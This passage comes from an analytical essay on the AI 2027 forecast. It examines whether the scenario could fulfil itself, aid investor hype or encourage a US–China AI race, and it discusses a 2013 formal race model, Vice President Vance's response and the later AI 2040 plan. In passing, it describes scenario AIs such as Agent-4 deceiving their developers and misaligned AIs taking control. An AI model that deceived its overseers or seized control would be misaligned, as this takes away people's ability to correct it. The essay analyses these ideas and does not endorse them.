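However, since August their forecasts have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for other slowdowns, but the team admitted that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had assumed the opposite. The new condition makes the forecasts clearer, but if companies or governments slow AI down in 2027, as the team is urging them to do, nobody will be able to tell whether the November forecast was right. The bet with Basch, as the team announced it, has no such condition, so they will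 owe him $100 if a pause keeps AI below the superhuman coder milestone until the end of 2028.

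## The charge that the forecast helps to bring itself about

Some critics think *AI 2027* could help its own forecast come true by persuading people that superintelligence is close and that they had better hurry. If the scenario instead frightens people into slowing AI down, it will have helped to prevent what it forecast, and its authors will be relieved.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this effect the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay. In his main example, depositors hear a false rumour that a healthy bank is failing and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. A forecast of superintelligence can't fulfil itself as directly, because believing it doesn't make a training run work. But belief can attract money and engineers and make governments impatient, and any of these could make superintelligence arrive sooner.

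The authors expected the charge. In the introduction to *AI 2027*, they write that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. In footnote 4 on the website, they say that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They write that they "emphatically are not doing this" and "hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Kokotajlo made the same distinction on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. When Patel asked whether it would be good for the leading AI company and the government to become as close as they do in the story, Kokotajlo said no and explained that he was describing what he expected.

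The footnote is a good answer to anyone who thinks the authors want these events to happen, but it doesn't address the effects of publishing. A depositor who passes on a rumour that her bank is failing still adds to the run on it, even if she only means to protect her friends. Whether the scenario does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and ordinary readers, investors and AI companies respond differently.

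### A future that looks fixed

Shortly after the launch, Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, wrote on social media that the attempt to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". The authors emphasized their forecasting credentials and presented their research as a very specific story, which she thought would make the events seem "basically inevitable" to people new to the subject. They did say they hoped the story wouldn't come true, but in a footnote inside a box that readers had to open. Above all, she accused them of burying the "leverage points for action", the places where people could still change the outcome.

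A sense of inevitability would speed up AI development indirectly. People who might have campaigned for regulation, or refused to work on dangerous projects, would decide there was no point, and AI companies would meet less resistance.

A few reports describe readers reacting like this. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation about her post, Huang said that a friend who works in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging. In a question-and-answer session on Alexander's blog, a reader wrote that most people they knew who took *AI 2027* seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many readers despaired and how many got to work. But both concern people who already cared about the problem, and the authors had the most to lose by discouraging them.

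The story's two endings are only a limited answer to Huang, because readers don't get to choose between them until the story reaches October 2027, after two and a half years of events in which they choose nothing. By then AIs do nearly all the research and China is two months behind. Huang also found it bleak that the fate of humanity should depend on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6, since that leaves the decision to a couple of people whom almost no reader will influence. Her interviewer noticed earlier decision points in the story, but AI 2027 follows only one branch from each. For example, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 because OpenBrain hasn't secured it well enough. A company or a government could have started work on better security in April 2025, and a version of the story in which the theft fails would have shown readers what that work might achieve.

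Lifland told AXRP that the team included a second ending partly because it worried that a single one would make the authors look more confident than they were. He also said that they had tried for some time to write a better slowdown ending. In the published one, a pause of a few months is enough to solve alignment, which requires luck. They wanted an ending that would still go well if the problem took much longer, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic to them. Forecasters who look for a good outcome and find only one that depends on luck should report that, even if it discourages people. Describing the failed attempts too would have helped readers judge whether a good outcome really depended on so much luck or the authors had missed something. Huang suspected that they had, because she thought they underrated people's ability to coordinate, which is central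 to most thinking about climate change and almost absent from the slowdown ending.

Kokotajlo answered Huang online, and she summarised his reply in the podcast. By her account, he said the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. The team would present a positive vision and policy recommendations later, he said, and people would understand these better once they knew where the world was heading by default. He also assumed there were "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public conversation to getting a handful of powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang replied that he probably underrated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't held the scenario back until the recommendations were ready.

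She was right about his influence. Lifland told AXRP that the authors hoped to reach a wide audience, and that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to people than an abstract argument. The website attracted millions of visitors. If the authors expect their story to have a large effect as a warning, they should also expect it to have a substantial effect when it discourages people.

Kokotajlo's point about the order of publication is better. Few people will read proposals for dealing with a danger they haven't heard of, and waiting would have delayed the public warning by months. In the question-and-answer session, the team told the reader who had written about despair that it planned a "playbook" for governments and AI companies, and that many things "must and can be done". But its scenario of recommendations, *AI 2040*, didn't come out until July 2026, 15 months after *AI 2027*. In the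 original story, OpenBrain announces AGI 27 months after publication, so anyone who believed the dates had to wait more than half that time to learn what the team wanted people to do. A page of provisional proposals in April 2025 would have answered much of Huang's objection and taken little effort.

She and her interviewer softened as they talked. The interviewer allowed that *AI 2027* was better than a bare yes-or-no prediction market because it at least describes a pathway. They also discussed a forecast that may have defeated itself. Before the 2016 American election, forecasters strongly favoured Hillary Clinton, and some people later suggested that her supporters stayed at home because they thought she would win anyway. The interviewer admitted that nobody can confirm this. If it is true, it suggests that a forecast's effect depends on whether its audience thinks action is necessary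 and possible. Readers of *AI 2027* may think they ought to act but see nothing they can do. The interviewer imagined a better case, in which an alarmed reader writes to Congress.

### A story that investors might like

In August 2025 the blogger SE Gyges argued that *AI 2027* worked as a funding pitch for OpenAI. The company took in $3.7 billion and spent about $9 billion in 2024, and it was trying to raise $40 billion. Gyges estimated that it would run out of money within five years unless it raised more or changed course. Strong competition kept it from charging much more for its chatbots, so Gyges reasoned that its spending made sense only if future research would lead to something far more profitable than anything it sold.

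Gyges took OpenBrain, the leading AI company in AI 2027, for a lightly fictionalised OpenAI. If the task were to persuade investors who would believe anything to hand over $40 billion, Gyges wrote, "I would just read AI 2027 out loud to them." In the scenario, OpenBrain stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals, a lead that outsiders would find almost impossible to check. By October 2027 it is worth $8 trillion and has annualised revenue of $191 billion. Even in the slowdown ending, it acquires most of its American competitors' computing power.

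Gyges thought Kokotajlo was promoting OpenAI unintentionally, because he had absorbed the company's view of the future while he worked there and couldn't see outside it. Gyges also suspected motivated reasoning, since Kokotajlo probably still owned OpenAI shares. Kokotajlo did still hold them in May 2024, but he had earlier risked losing them to stay free to criticise the company, so protecting their value is an unlikely motive.

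A LessWrong member who reposted the essay with comments defended the authors. The member quoted the fourth footnote, pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, and argued that the story would work just as well if OpenBrain were some other company. Gyges replied that people broadly take the scenario as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and that a person can leave a company over one disagreement and still share most of its assumptions.

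A few months earlier, the authors had answered another critic, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, who had argued that AI companies would need successful products to keep investors interested. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the team replied that investors were already "beating at their doors", and gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion but had never made a product. The team thought private demonstrations would keep the money coming during the year of the intelligence explosion.

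If investors were already keen to fund AI companies, one more optimistic story could add only a little. OpenAI announced its $40 billion funding round on 31 March 2025, three days before *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario can't have prompted it. By the end of that year, the company's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, which gave investors an ordinary commercial reason to pay more for its shares. The largest investors can also question AI companies' executives and see their unreleased models, so they have little need for a public website.

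Safe Superintelligence is an awkward example for the authors, though. Investors who value a company without a product at $30 billion are betting that superintelligence is achievable and enormously valuable, and *AI 2027* is one of the most persuasive arguments for that view. Huang described the general mechanism in Reboot: hype draws venture capital to a technology, which then wins the market because of that capital.

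An investor who believed all of the race ending would have no reason to invest, because in that ending almost everyone who might enjoy the profits is dead by mid-2030. The danger comes from an investor who believes the part about growth but dismisses the part about extinction as science fiction. That is easy to do because the growth comes first and continues trends that anyone can look up. The authors did nothing to encourage this reading, but they can't prevent it.

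### Companies that already believed

A forecast could make AI companies less careful by convincing each of them that AGI is near and that the others believe so too. A company that expects AGI in 30 years has time to spend an extra year on safety, but if it thinks a competitor may get there next spring, that extra year could lose it the race.

The authors answer that the companies were convinced long before AI 2027 appeared. Its introduction opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have predicted AGI within five years. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on building "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues, in a conversation for Lawfare, that the founders of these three companies had set out to build AI better than humans at everything, knowing that it might produce either a utopia or human extinction.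 These ideas "were there at the founding", he said, and were part of the reason many employees had joined. He added that people inside the companies had been discussing them for years. Kokotajlo was explaining where the scenario came from, not rebutting an accusation, but his account is probably the best evidence the authors have.

It is convincing about the people who run those companies. They know what their unreleased models can do and roughly how much computing power they will have next year. An outside forecast based on public information would rarely convince them that AGI was closer than they thought.

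This answer is less convincing about everyone else, and the history Kokotajlo cited also supports the critics. In the early 2010s, some of the people who heard warnings about advanced AI decided to found companies to build it. If talk of superintelligence helped to create some of today's competitors, it could create more. It could also intensify the existing race. A billionaire may back another laboratory, a board may approve a larger data centre, or a talented engineer may leave a university for a company because the next two years seem decisive. A new forecast can do less harm because the race already existed, but it can still do some.

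The same reasoning limits the good the scenario can do. If the heads of AI companies had heard it all before, they had also heard about the danger, and *AI 2027* was unlikely to make them more careful. The authors can claim a large benefit and a small harm only if the public learned a lot from the scenario while the companies, which could do the most damage with the idea, learned little. This is plausible, and it fits Kokotajlo's preference for a broad public conversation. But government officials, including Vice President Vance, have also read the scenario. The argument is harder to apply to officials because many of them had thought little about AGI, and they can start a race as well as stop one.

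AI companies also train their models on text from the web, so future models will learn from the story of Agent-4. A writer on LessWrong wondered whether some things are better left unwritten, in case they teach an AI to turn on people. That would help to fulfil the scenario's prediction of misalignment, even if its dates were wrong. The writer saw little hope of steering AIs by leaving things unwritten, because novelists had for decades described machines that outgrow their makers. *AI 2027* adds little to those stories, although it is more specific than most about how a language model might deceive its developers.

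### When knowing more makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a formal model to argue that information can make an AI race more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

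A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete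 safety.

Suppose two teams have the greatest enmity, *e* = 1, and *µ* = 2, so that a team could gain at most half the range of capability by abandoning all precautions. The results depend heavily on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Safety the winning team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
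| Both teams' capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities have no reason to take risks, because each must assume it is average. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks. When both teams' capabilities are public, a leader with a rival just behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, and only a team with a comfortable lead can be careful without risking its lead.

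Armstrong and colleagues found, however, that when enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information, where each team knows only about itself. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Complete ignorance is always the safest state in their model.

All of this concerns what teams know about their own and their rivals' capabilities, not published timelines, and Google can't learn from *AI 2027* how far ahead OpenAI is. The nearest connection is the paper's remark that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A forecast that settled that question would move every team out of the safest row of the table, but *AI 2027* didn't settle it. Its authors' estimates differed by years,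 and the leading companies had better information.

Under this model, if the scenario does make a race more dangerous, it could do so by attracting new competitors or making existing ones more hostile. Adding a third team to the example raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 33% when the teams know nothing, and from 42% to 53% when they know everything. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams lowers the chance from 42% to 23%. A story that had either effect would therefore do more harm than one that merely gave a date.

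The model also leaves out the main benefit the authors hoped for. Real companies may underestimate the danger, and a warning that corrected their mistake would make them more careful. The model's teams always know exactly how dangerous their choices are, so a warning can't help them in this way. One therefore can't use the model to weigh a warning's benefits against its harms.

Later work is more hopeful about what rivals can do with their knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a competition over time in which the leader can offer to share some discoveries if the laggard gives up a different, dangerous kind of technology. This bargain can hold without an outside enforcer, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader breaks its word. When the rewards of winning are high, however, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Presumably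 they also need a fair idea of how large the gap is, so secrecy could rule out a deal that would have made both safer. Armstrong and colleagues had similarly conceded that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind about secrecy. He told Patel that there is a good case for it, because a company that publishes its research gives up the lead it needs to be careful. But he no longer believed that the leading company would use its lead responsibly. He wanted more openness so that the public would become alarmed and researchers outside the companies could work on alignment. The group's 2026 plan goes much further. As Lawfare describes it, the United States and China become extremely transparent about AI research to prevent a race. This is compatible with the 2013 model, in which information is dangerous to teams competing without an agreement.

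### Whether anyone changed course

Neither Huang nor Gyges names an investor who put money into AI because of *AI 2027*, or a laboratory that moved faster because of it. In its account of the scenario's first weeks, the team mentions a talk at OpenAI but no decision that followed from it. There are plausible ways the scenario could have sped AI up, but these sources contain no direct evidence that it did.

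The lack of evidence doesn't clear the authors, because evidence would be hard to find even if the effect were real. Investors seldom publish their reasons, and an executive who had cut a safety test after reading the scenario would be unlikely to mention it. The best evidence would be a fundraising document that used the scenario, or engineers who said it had persuaded them to join an AI company. A survey of people who changed jobs in 2025 could look for such engineers quite cheaply, and could also ask whether the scenario had persuaded anyone to move into safety work.

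The pace of AI progress gives a rough upper limit on how much *AI 2027* could have helped to bring its forecast about. A strong effect should have moved progress closer to the predicted schedule, but AI advanced at only about 65% of the predicted speed in 2025, when millions of people first read the scenario. Progress sped up in 2026, so this limit applies only to the first year. Even in 2025, *AI 2027* might have sped up progress slightly, and the figures are too uncertain to show a difference of a few weeks.

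## The charge that the story argues for beating China

SE Gyges, who also called *AI 2027* a funding pitch, wrote on LessWrong that readers broadly take the scenario as a cautionary tale, but think it warns them about China rather than about unsafe AI. If Gyges is right, this matters because, in the 2013 model of AI races, teams take more risks when they fear a rival's success. A story that made Americans more afraid of losing could therefore do more harm than one that only persuaded them AGI was near.

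### Where rivalry drives the plot

In late 2025, OpenBrain makes its first big decision in *AI 2027*. It concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors.

In the scenario's mid-2026 entry, "China Wakes Up", party hawks warn China's General Secretary, who has always preferred factories to software companies, that he can't ignore the AI race any longer. He begins to nationalise AI research and sends more than 80% of new chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Other party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. China's spies think they may get only one chance to steal an OpenBrain model, so its leaders decide to wait for something better than Agent-1. They steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

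The theft makes the Americans more suspicious of one another as well as of China. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. By May, new security clearance rules have pushed out some foreigners and people with suspect politics. OpenBrain also loses employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers. Because of the race, OpenBrain now has fewer of the people most likely to argue for caution.

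In August the president wonders whether the AIs are really on America's side, but his officials believe they must keep building more capable ones or "catastrophically lose to China". They draw up plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and ask the Pentagon how it would attack Chinese ones. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but the government prefers to increase its lead. China has more reason to want a treaty because it is behind, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement. When the Oversight Committee votes in October, DeepCent is only two months behind. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario adds that the people voting would lose a lot of power if they slowed down.

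A careful reader will see AI 2027 as an account of how a race leads people to make bad decisions. It says that officials have to continue "in their eyes", which leaves open whether they are right. One takeaway in its summary is that an international race will lead to "cutting corners on safety". Even the theft is partly OpenBrain's fault, because the company mostly stops its security staff from doing anything that would slow research. Kokotajlo said in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that real companies make the same choice because they fear falling behind rivals.

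In AI 2027, OpenBrain also uses the Chinese threat to get government help. Kokotajlo told Patel that OpenBrain deliberately frightens the president with demonstrations of what AI could do, then lobbies him to cut red tape and help it go faster. Alexander added that the way to win the president over is to play up national security. Kokotajlo has since described the government in the story as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists.

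Readers can easily miss all this the first time through. The phrase "in their eyes" is only three words long, and China's approaches about a treaty get one sentence, while the theft has its own chapter and an appendix.

### Two endings and two deals

In the race ending, competition with China helps get everyone killed. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Their AI uses the race as an excuse to get itself deployed more widely. The Americans turn down the treaty China offers, and the eventual peace is a bargain between two misaligned AIs.

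In the slowdown ending, the United States uses its lead to make its AI safe and then starts racing again. In his conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Kokotajlo said that in both endings the president and the company had superintelligent AIs build weapons and factories "to beat China". The slowdown ending closes with a deal between the United States and China's misaligned AI, which gets some resources in deep space in return for cooperating.

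Both endings have a US–China deal, but the two governments never agree to stop while they still control their AIs. In the story, a country facing a rival can either race and lose control, or pause for a few months, recover its lead and win. The only other options are proposals that the Americans reject.

It is strange that neither ending of AI 2027 centres on negotiating a deal, because Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there is strong demand for some kind of deal in probably a majority of the group's war games. The players worry about misalignment and unemployment, and about what the other side will build if they hold back. But each side fears that the other will sign an agreement and then run self-improving AIs in a hidden data centre. A third ending about that negotiation, even a failed one, would have made it much harder to read the story as an argument for beating China.

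### Safety and victory as the same cause

In AI 2027, America's AI ends up aligned in one of the two endings, and China's in neither. Gyges's best argument is that this makes safety and an American victory the same goal. The endings cover only two of the four possible combinations, leaving out both in which China's AI is aligned.

| | China's AI is misaligned | China's AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
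| **America's AI is misaligned** | Race ending | Not shown |
| **America's AI is aligned** | Slowdown ending | Not shown |

The threat from China drives most of the plot, and Gyges also suspected that it overshadowed the safety message because Alexander had rewritten the material to be more entertaining. Gyges thought that only readers who already cared a great deal about AI safety would think safety was the main point.

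The LessWrong member who had reposted Gyges's essay answered that nationality is irrelevant. China's AI is misaligned in both endings because China never slows down to fix it, and America's AI is misaligned in the race ending for the same reason. If China took its time while the United States rushed, America's AI might destroy the world or sell it to the Chinese Communist Party. A misaligned superintelligence is a disaster whoever builds it, so the important thing is that the first one is aligned. The race ending supports this reply, since the Americans who refuse to slow down die along with everyone else.

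The reply is right about the logic of the story, but it doesn't fully answer a complaint about the impression the story leaves. Readers never see Chinese caution save anyone, or two countries with obedient AIs trying to share the world. The member admitted not knowing how to rewrite the scenario to make its point unmistakable, and wondered about a version in which the good side cares less about alignment than the bad side. A version like that would fill the top right of the table. The authors may have found it implausible, because a country that is behind has less time for safety. That would be a fair reason for forecasters to leave it out, though the story would still favour one country.

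Harms defended the scenario on different grounds in his essay for MIRI. He agreed that people mustn't assume they have to race or that binding agreements are impossible. But he thought that abandoning the race would require everyone to know why racing is a bad strategy, and that documents like *AI 2027* help spread that knowledge.

Gyges also complained that the story removes all of OpenBrain's American competitors, which suits anyone who wants one national champion. The AI Futures Project team has since tried a different assumption in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. There, a company that paused for three months would lose its lead to another American company before it had to worry about China.

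Like *AI 2027*, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* presents two dated futures, but it openly argues for beating China, stating that democracies must lead in AI development. In its bad future, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI with the help of American computing power. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the United States is ahead of China, but its lead protects no one when the AIs take over.

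### What the authors say about racing

When Patel suggested on launch day that the scenario showed it was a mistake to race against China, Kokotajlo replied, "Not saying that." He thought it would be "quite bad" for China to get superintelligence first. He said the United States couldn't just slow down on its own and let China take the lead, but that it would lose control of its AIs if it raced at full speed. The country somehow had to do more alignment research, he said, without slowing so much that China won. He put the chance of doom at about 70%, partly because so many things had to go right. Alexander, who was less sure that alignment would fail, put it at about 20%.

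Kokotajlo's description sounds a lot like the slowdown ending, in which the United States does that and succeeds. In October 2025, however, he told 80,000 Hours that the slowdown ending was "not our recommendation" and called it an "incredibly terrifying path" on which humanity gets lucky. The team had started with an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly produce it.

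According to Kokotajlo, a significant number of people at AI companies are aiming for something like this ending. They want to win the race, use their lead to work on safety, and then go back to beating China. He disagreed. He wanted regulation at home, international deals that would apply similar rules everywhere, and more research into ways for each side to check what the other's chips are doing. He said it is already fairly easy to find out where chips are and whether they are switched on. It is harder to tell whether they are training a new model or only running an old one, and harder still to do so without exposing state secrets. Kokotajlo's group later wrote an agreement of this kind into *AI 2040*.

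These positions are consistent because Kokotajlo opposes a pause by one side but favours one by both. He told 80,000 Hours that the danger is existential "if one side is racing and the other side isn't", and that he hoped leaders would coordinate instead. But AI 2027 doesn't present the course he prefers, and its happier ending shows a plan he considers irresponsible.

The AI Futures Project's spring 2025 blog post *Why America Wins* gives the critics better evidence than the scenario does. It says that the team worries most about misalignment and "would be happiest if America and China stopped racing". It then tells people who care more about the arms race that nothing is more important than enforcing the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The post argues that the American government would put this above Ukraine, immigration and even national defence if it understood the stakes.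 The agency in charge has a budget of only $200 million, and a few hundred million dollars more would, it says, be enough "to decisively win the AI race".

Someone worried about safety has a reason to want tighter restrictions. In the slowdown ending, America's lead makes the pause possible, and a longer lead would allow a longer pause. The post also advises any administration that wants to be friendly to China to use the goodwill to negotiate a treaty on AI. But it tells the government that slight differences in enforcement could decide whether America or China totally dominates the future. An official who believed that would find it hard to offer China a deal. Tighter restrictions might also make China more willing to attack Taiwan, as the hawks in the team's own story want to do, and the post doesn't weigh that risk.

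### Whether America would be ahead

The slowdown ending depends on the size of the American lead. If China were level in October 2027, a vote to slow down would put China ahead, and the ending would no longer work as a story about how caution can succeed.

The team acknowledged in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that many readers thought it had underestimated China. It answered them in *Why America Wins*, mainly by comparing the two countries' computing power. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips suitable for AI, and China about 15%. In 2025 Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and restrictions had made their computing power about 60% more expensive. These figures imply that Chinese companies were buying around a sixth as much computing power (1 ÷ (4 × 1.6) ≈ 0.16), so the gap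 was unlikely to close soon.

The American lead is much smaller when one compares single projects, because American chips are spread among many companies. The AI Futures Project expected China to pool two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, while the leading American company would have 15–20%. It therefore expected China to be only three to six months behind. In the story, China is only two months behind by August 2027.

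The post is less persuasive about talent. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The team doubted that this gave China an advantage over America, which attracts researchers from everywhere, but allowed for an advantage of two to four times. It wrote that such an advantage "barely even registers" on the scale of its takeoff model, in which a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would make progress only 25 times faster.

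But a small advantage can matter more than that comparison suggests. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If each doubling multiplied the speed of progress by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.4, and two doublings would make progress nearly twice as fast. The true figure should be somewhat lower, since the model's extra researchers are also better than ordinary ones. The advantage would still matter in a race that may be decided by two months.

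Harms expected a much stronger China. In his MIRI essay he wrote that he wasn't convinced its leaders felt they were falling behind. He thought they were happy to follow closely and copy, and would rather steal algorithms than risk their best spies on stealing a model's weights. He also distrusted the idea that a government "wakes up", because most people change their minds gradually. By August 2027, he suggested, China might be level or even ahead, with worse hardware but better algorithms, because it had brought its researchers together and the West hadn't. He thought that if either the US or China stopped and went back to older models, the other would overtake it, and that only a global moratorium seemed likely to work.

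So far the evidence favours the team. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan reported that China's best models still trailed America's by several months or more, and that a shortage of computing power was holding back Chinese companies. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This doesn't refute Harms, because he expected China to catch up after it had centralised its research, and the team saw no sign in 2026 that it had.

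The post also concedes that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion doesn't happen until the 2030s, because it may be making large numbers of its own chips by then. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when the scenario came out, so by the team's own reasoning, he saw a roughly even chance of a future in which America's advantage had shrunk or disappeared. The November 2026 forecasts, which put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, make the American lead more plausible again but leave less time for any agreement with China.

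### The vice president's answer

Vice President Vance discussed the scenario seven weeks after it came out, in an interview in Rome with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. AI wasn't the main topic. Metacast's summary of the episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), mentions it after religion, immigration, trade and industrial policy. Vance said he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast.

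Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had talked earlier about the arms race, said he didn't know. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He said Americans might then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Gyges saw this as proof that if *AI 2027* was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, rather than see a pause as something that might help China, it had "failed completely".

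Another LessWrong commenter called that reading uncharitable. The commenter argued that American policymakers had been competing with China for more than a decade and usually responded to any new technology by saying America must get there first. It was therefore remarkable that Vice President Vance hadn't dismissed a pause and had reasonably asked whether China would join in. The commenter considered this an "immensely positive outcome for any single piece of writing". Gyges replied that a pause will lose "100 times out of 100" if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China. The member who had reposted Gyges's essay was less pleased that Vance had read the scenario so soon after its release, and called this a partial success that might be worse than a failure.

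Both sides can find support in Vance's answer. "I don't know" leaves more room for stopping than a refusal would, and it came from someone with real influence over AI policy. But Douthat had asked about AI getting out of control, and Vance described only the danger of stopping, which is the same mistake the Americans make in the race ending.

Like Vance, Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for America to stop while China carries on, so it would be unfair to say that Vance simply misread the scenario. But Vance's reply leaves out the rest of Kokotajlo's view, that racing is about as dangerous and that the way out is a deal each side can check. A reader could easily finish *AI 2027* without learning that its authors wanted such a deal. In the story, China keeps going during the slowdown and the United States still comes out ahead. This is an answer of sorts to Vance's question, but it will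 reassure only readers who trust the predicted American lead.

Less is known about what other officials thought of the scenario. By mid-April 2025, some "government or government adjacent" think tanks were discussing it, Lifland told Frazier and colleagues, but he didn't name them or describe their conclusions. When congressional staff play the tabletop exercise, China already has a stolen American model at the start. If they resemble the players Kokotajlo described, many still end up wanting a deal. This may be because someone in the exercise has to play China and explain what it fears, which readers of the story don't have to do.

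### What Vance might have said anyway

Washington was talking about an AI race well before April 2025. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration that January and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Wang and other technology leaders had made the same case for years. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, used China as an argument against AI safety regulation. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald write that Western leaders have recast competition with China in recent years as a winner-take-all race for AI supremacy.

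Vance had his own reasons to think this way. Welch profiled him for the newsletter ChinaTalk before the 2024 election, in *Vance on China Econ and AI*, and concluded that Vance wanted above all for the United States to be economically, militarily and culturally strong. Vance had already argued that Europe's loss of industry had weakened it and given power to China and Russia.

His answer to Douthat therefore fits at least three explanations. He might have said the same thing if he had never heard of *AI 2027*. The scenario might have made him more worried about China, as Gyges feared. Or it might have changed his answer from no to "I don't know", as the commenter hoped. To tell these apart, one would need to know how he would have answered before he read it, and preferably how similar officials who never read it would answer.

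Any other official who cites the scenario raises the same difficulty, because people tend to cite whatever supports the views they already hold. Someone who wants tighter export controls can point to the theft of Agent-2, and someone who wants a treaty can point to the one the Americans turn down.

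## From prediction to recommendation: AI 2040

*AI 2027* did not specify what its authors wanted governments to do. They set that out on 9 July 2026 in a second dated scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the launch post, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that the scenario shows what they think should happen and is "plausible enough to aim for".

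Larsen led the project, which took up most of the group's time for a year. Greenblatt, who had defended the takeoff forecast from outside, joined as an author. Alexander wrote parts of the text but isn't listed as a co-author, which left him freer to discuss it.

*AI 2027* said it was not making recommendations, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that America is wise in the scenario "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them.

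Readers can't easily tell AI 2040's predictions from its recommendations. Luisa Rodriguez raised this with Kokotajlo in a July interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said he felt "a bit bad about this" and that the team could have been clearer. He advised readers to treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction. For example, AI 2040 recommends paying every citizen a dividend from AI and sharing some of it abroad. In the story, foreigners get less than Americans because the authors expect that outcome, although they would prefer equal shares in the long run.

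### Five plans

AI advances more slowly in this story than in *AI 2027*. Companies still haven't fully automated coding in 2028, but they have become so rich and disruptive that AI dominates that year's presidential election. The candidates argue over five plans, which the authors order from fastest to slowest.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets AI companies race at full speed | No |
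| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China | No |
| B | Slows down and holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
| A | Develops AI slowly and openly while each side checks the other | Yes |
| S | Shuts down the development of more advanced AI | Yes |

*AI 2040* includes a short scenario for each alternative. In the scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check whether the United States is complying. Plan C closely resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

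### How the deal works

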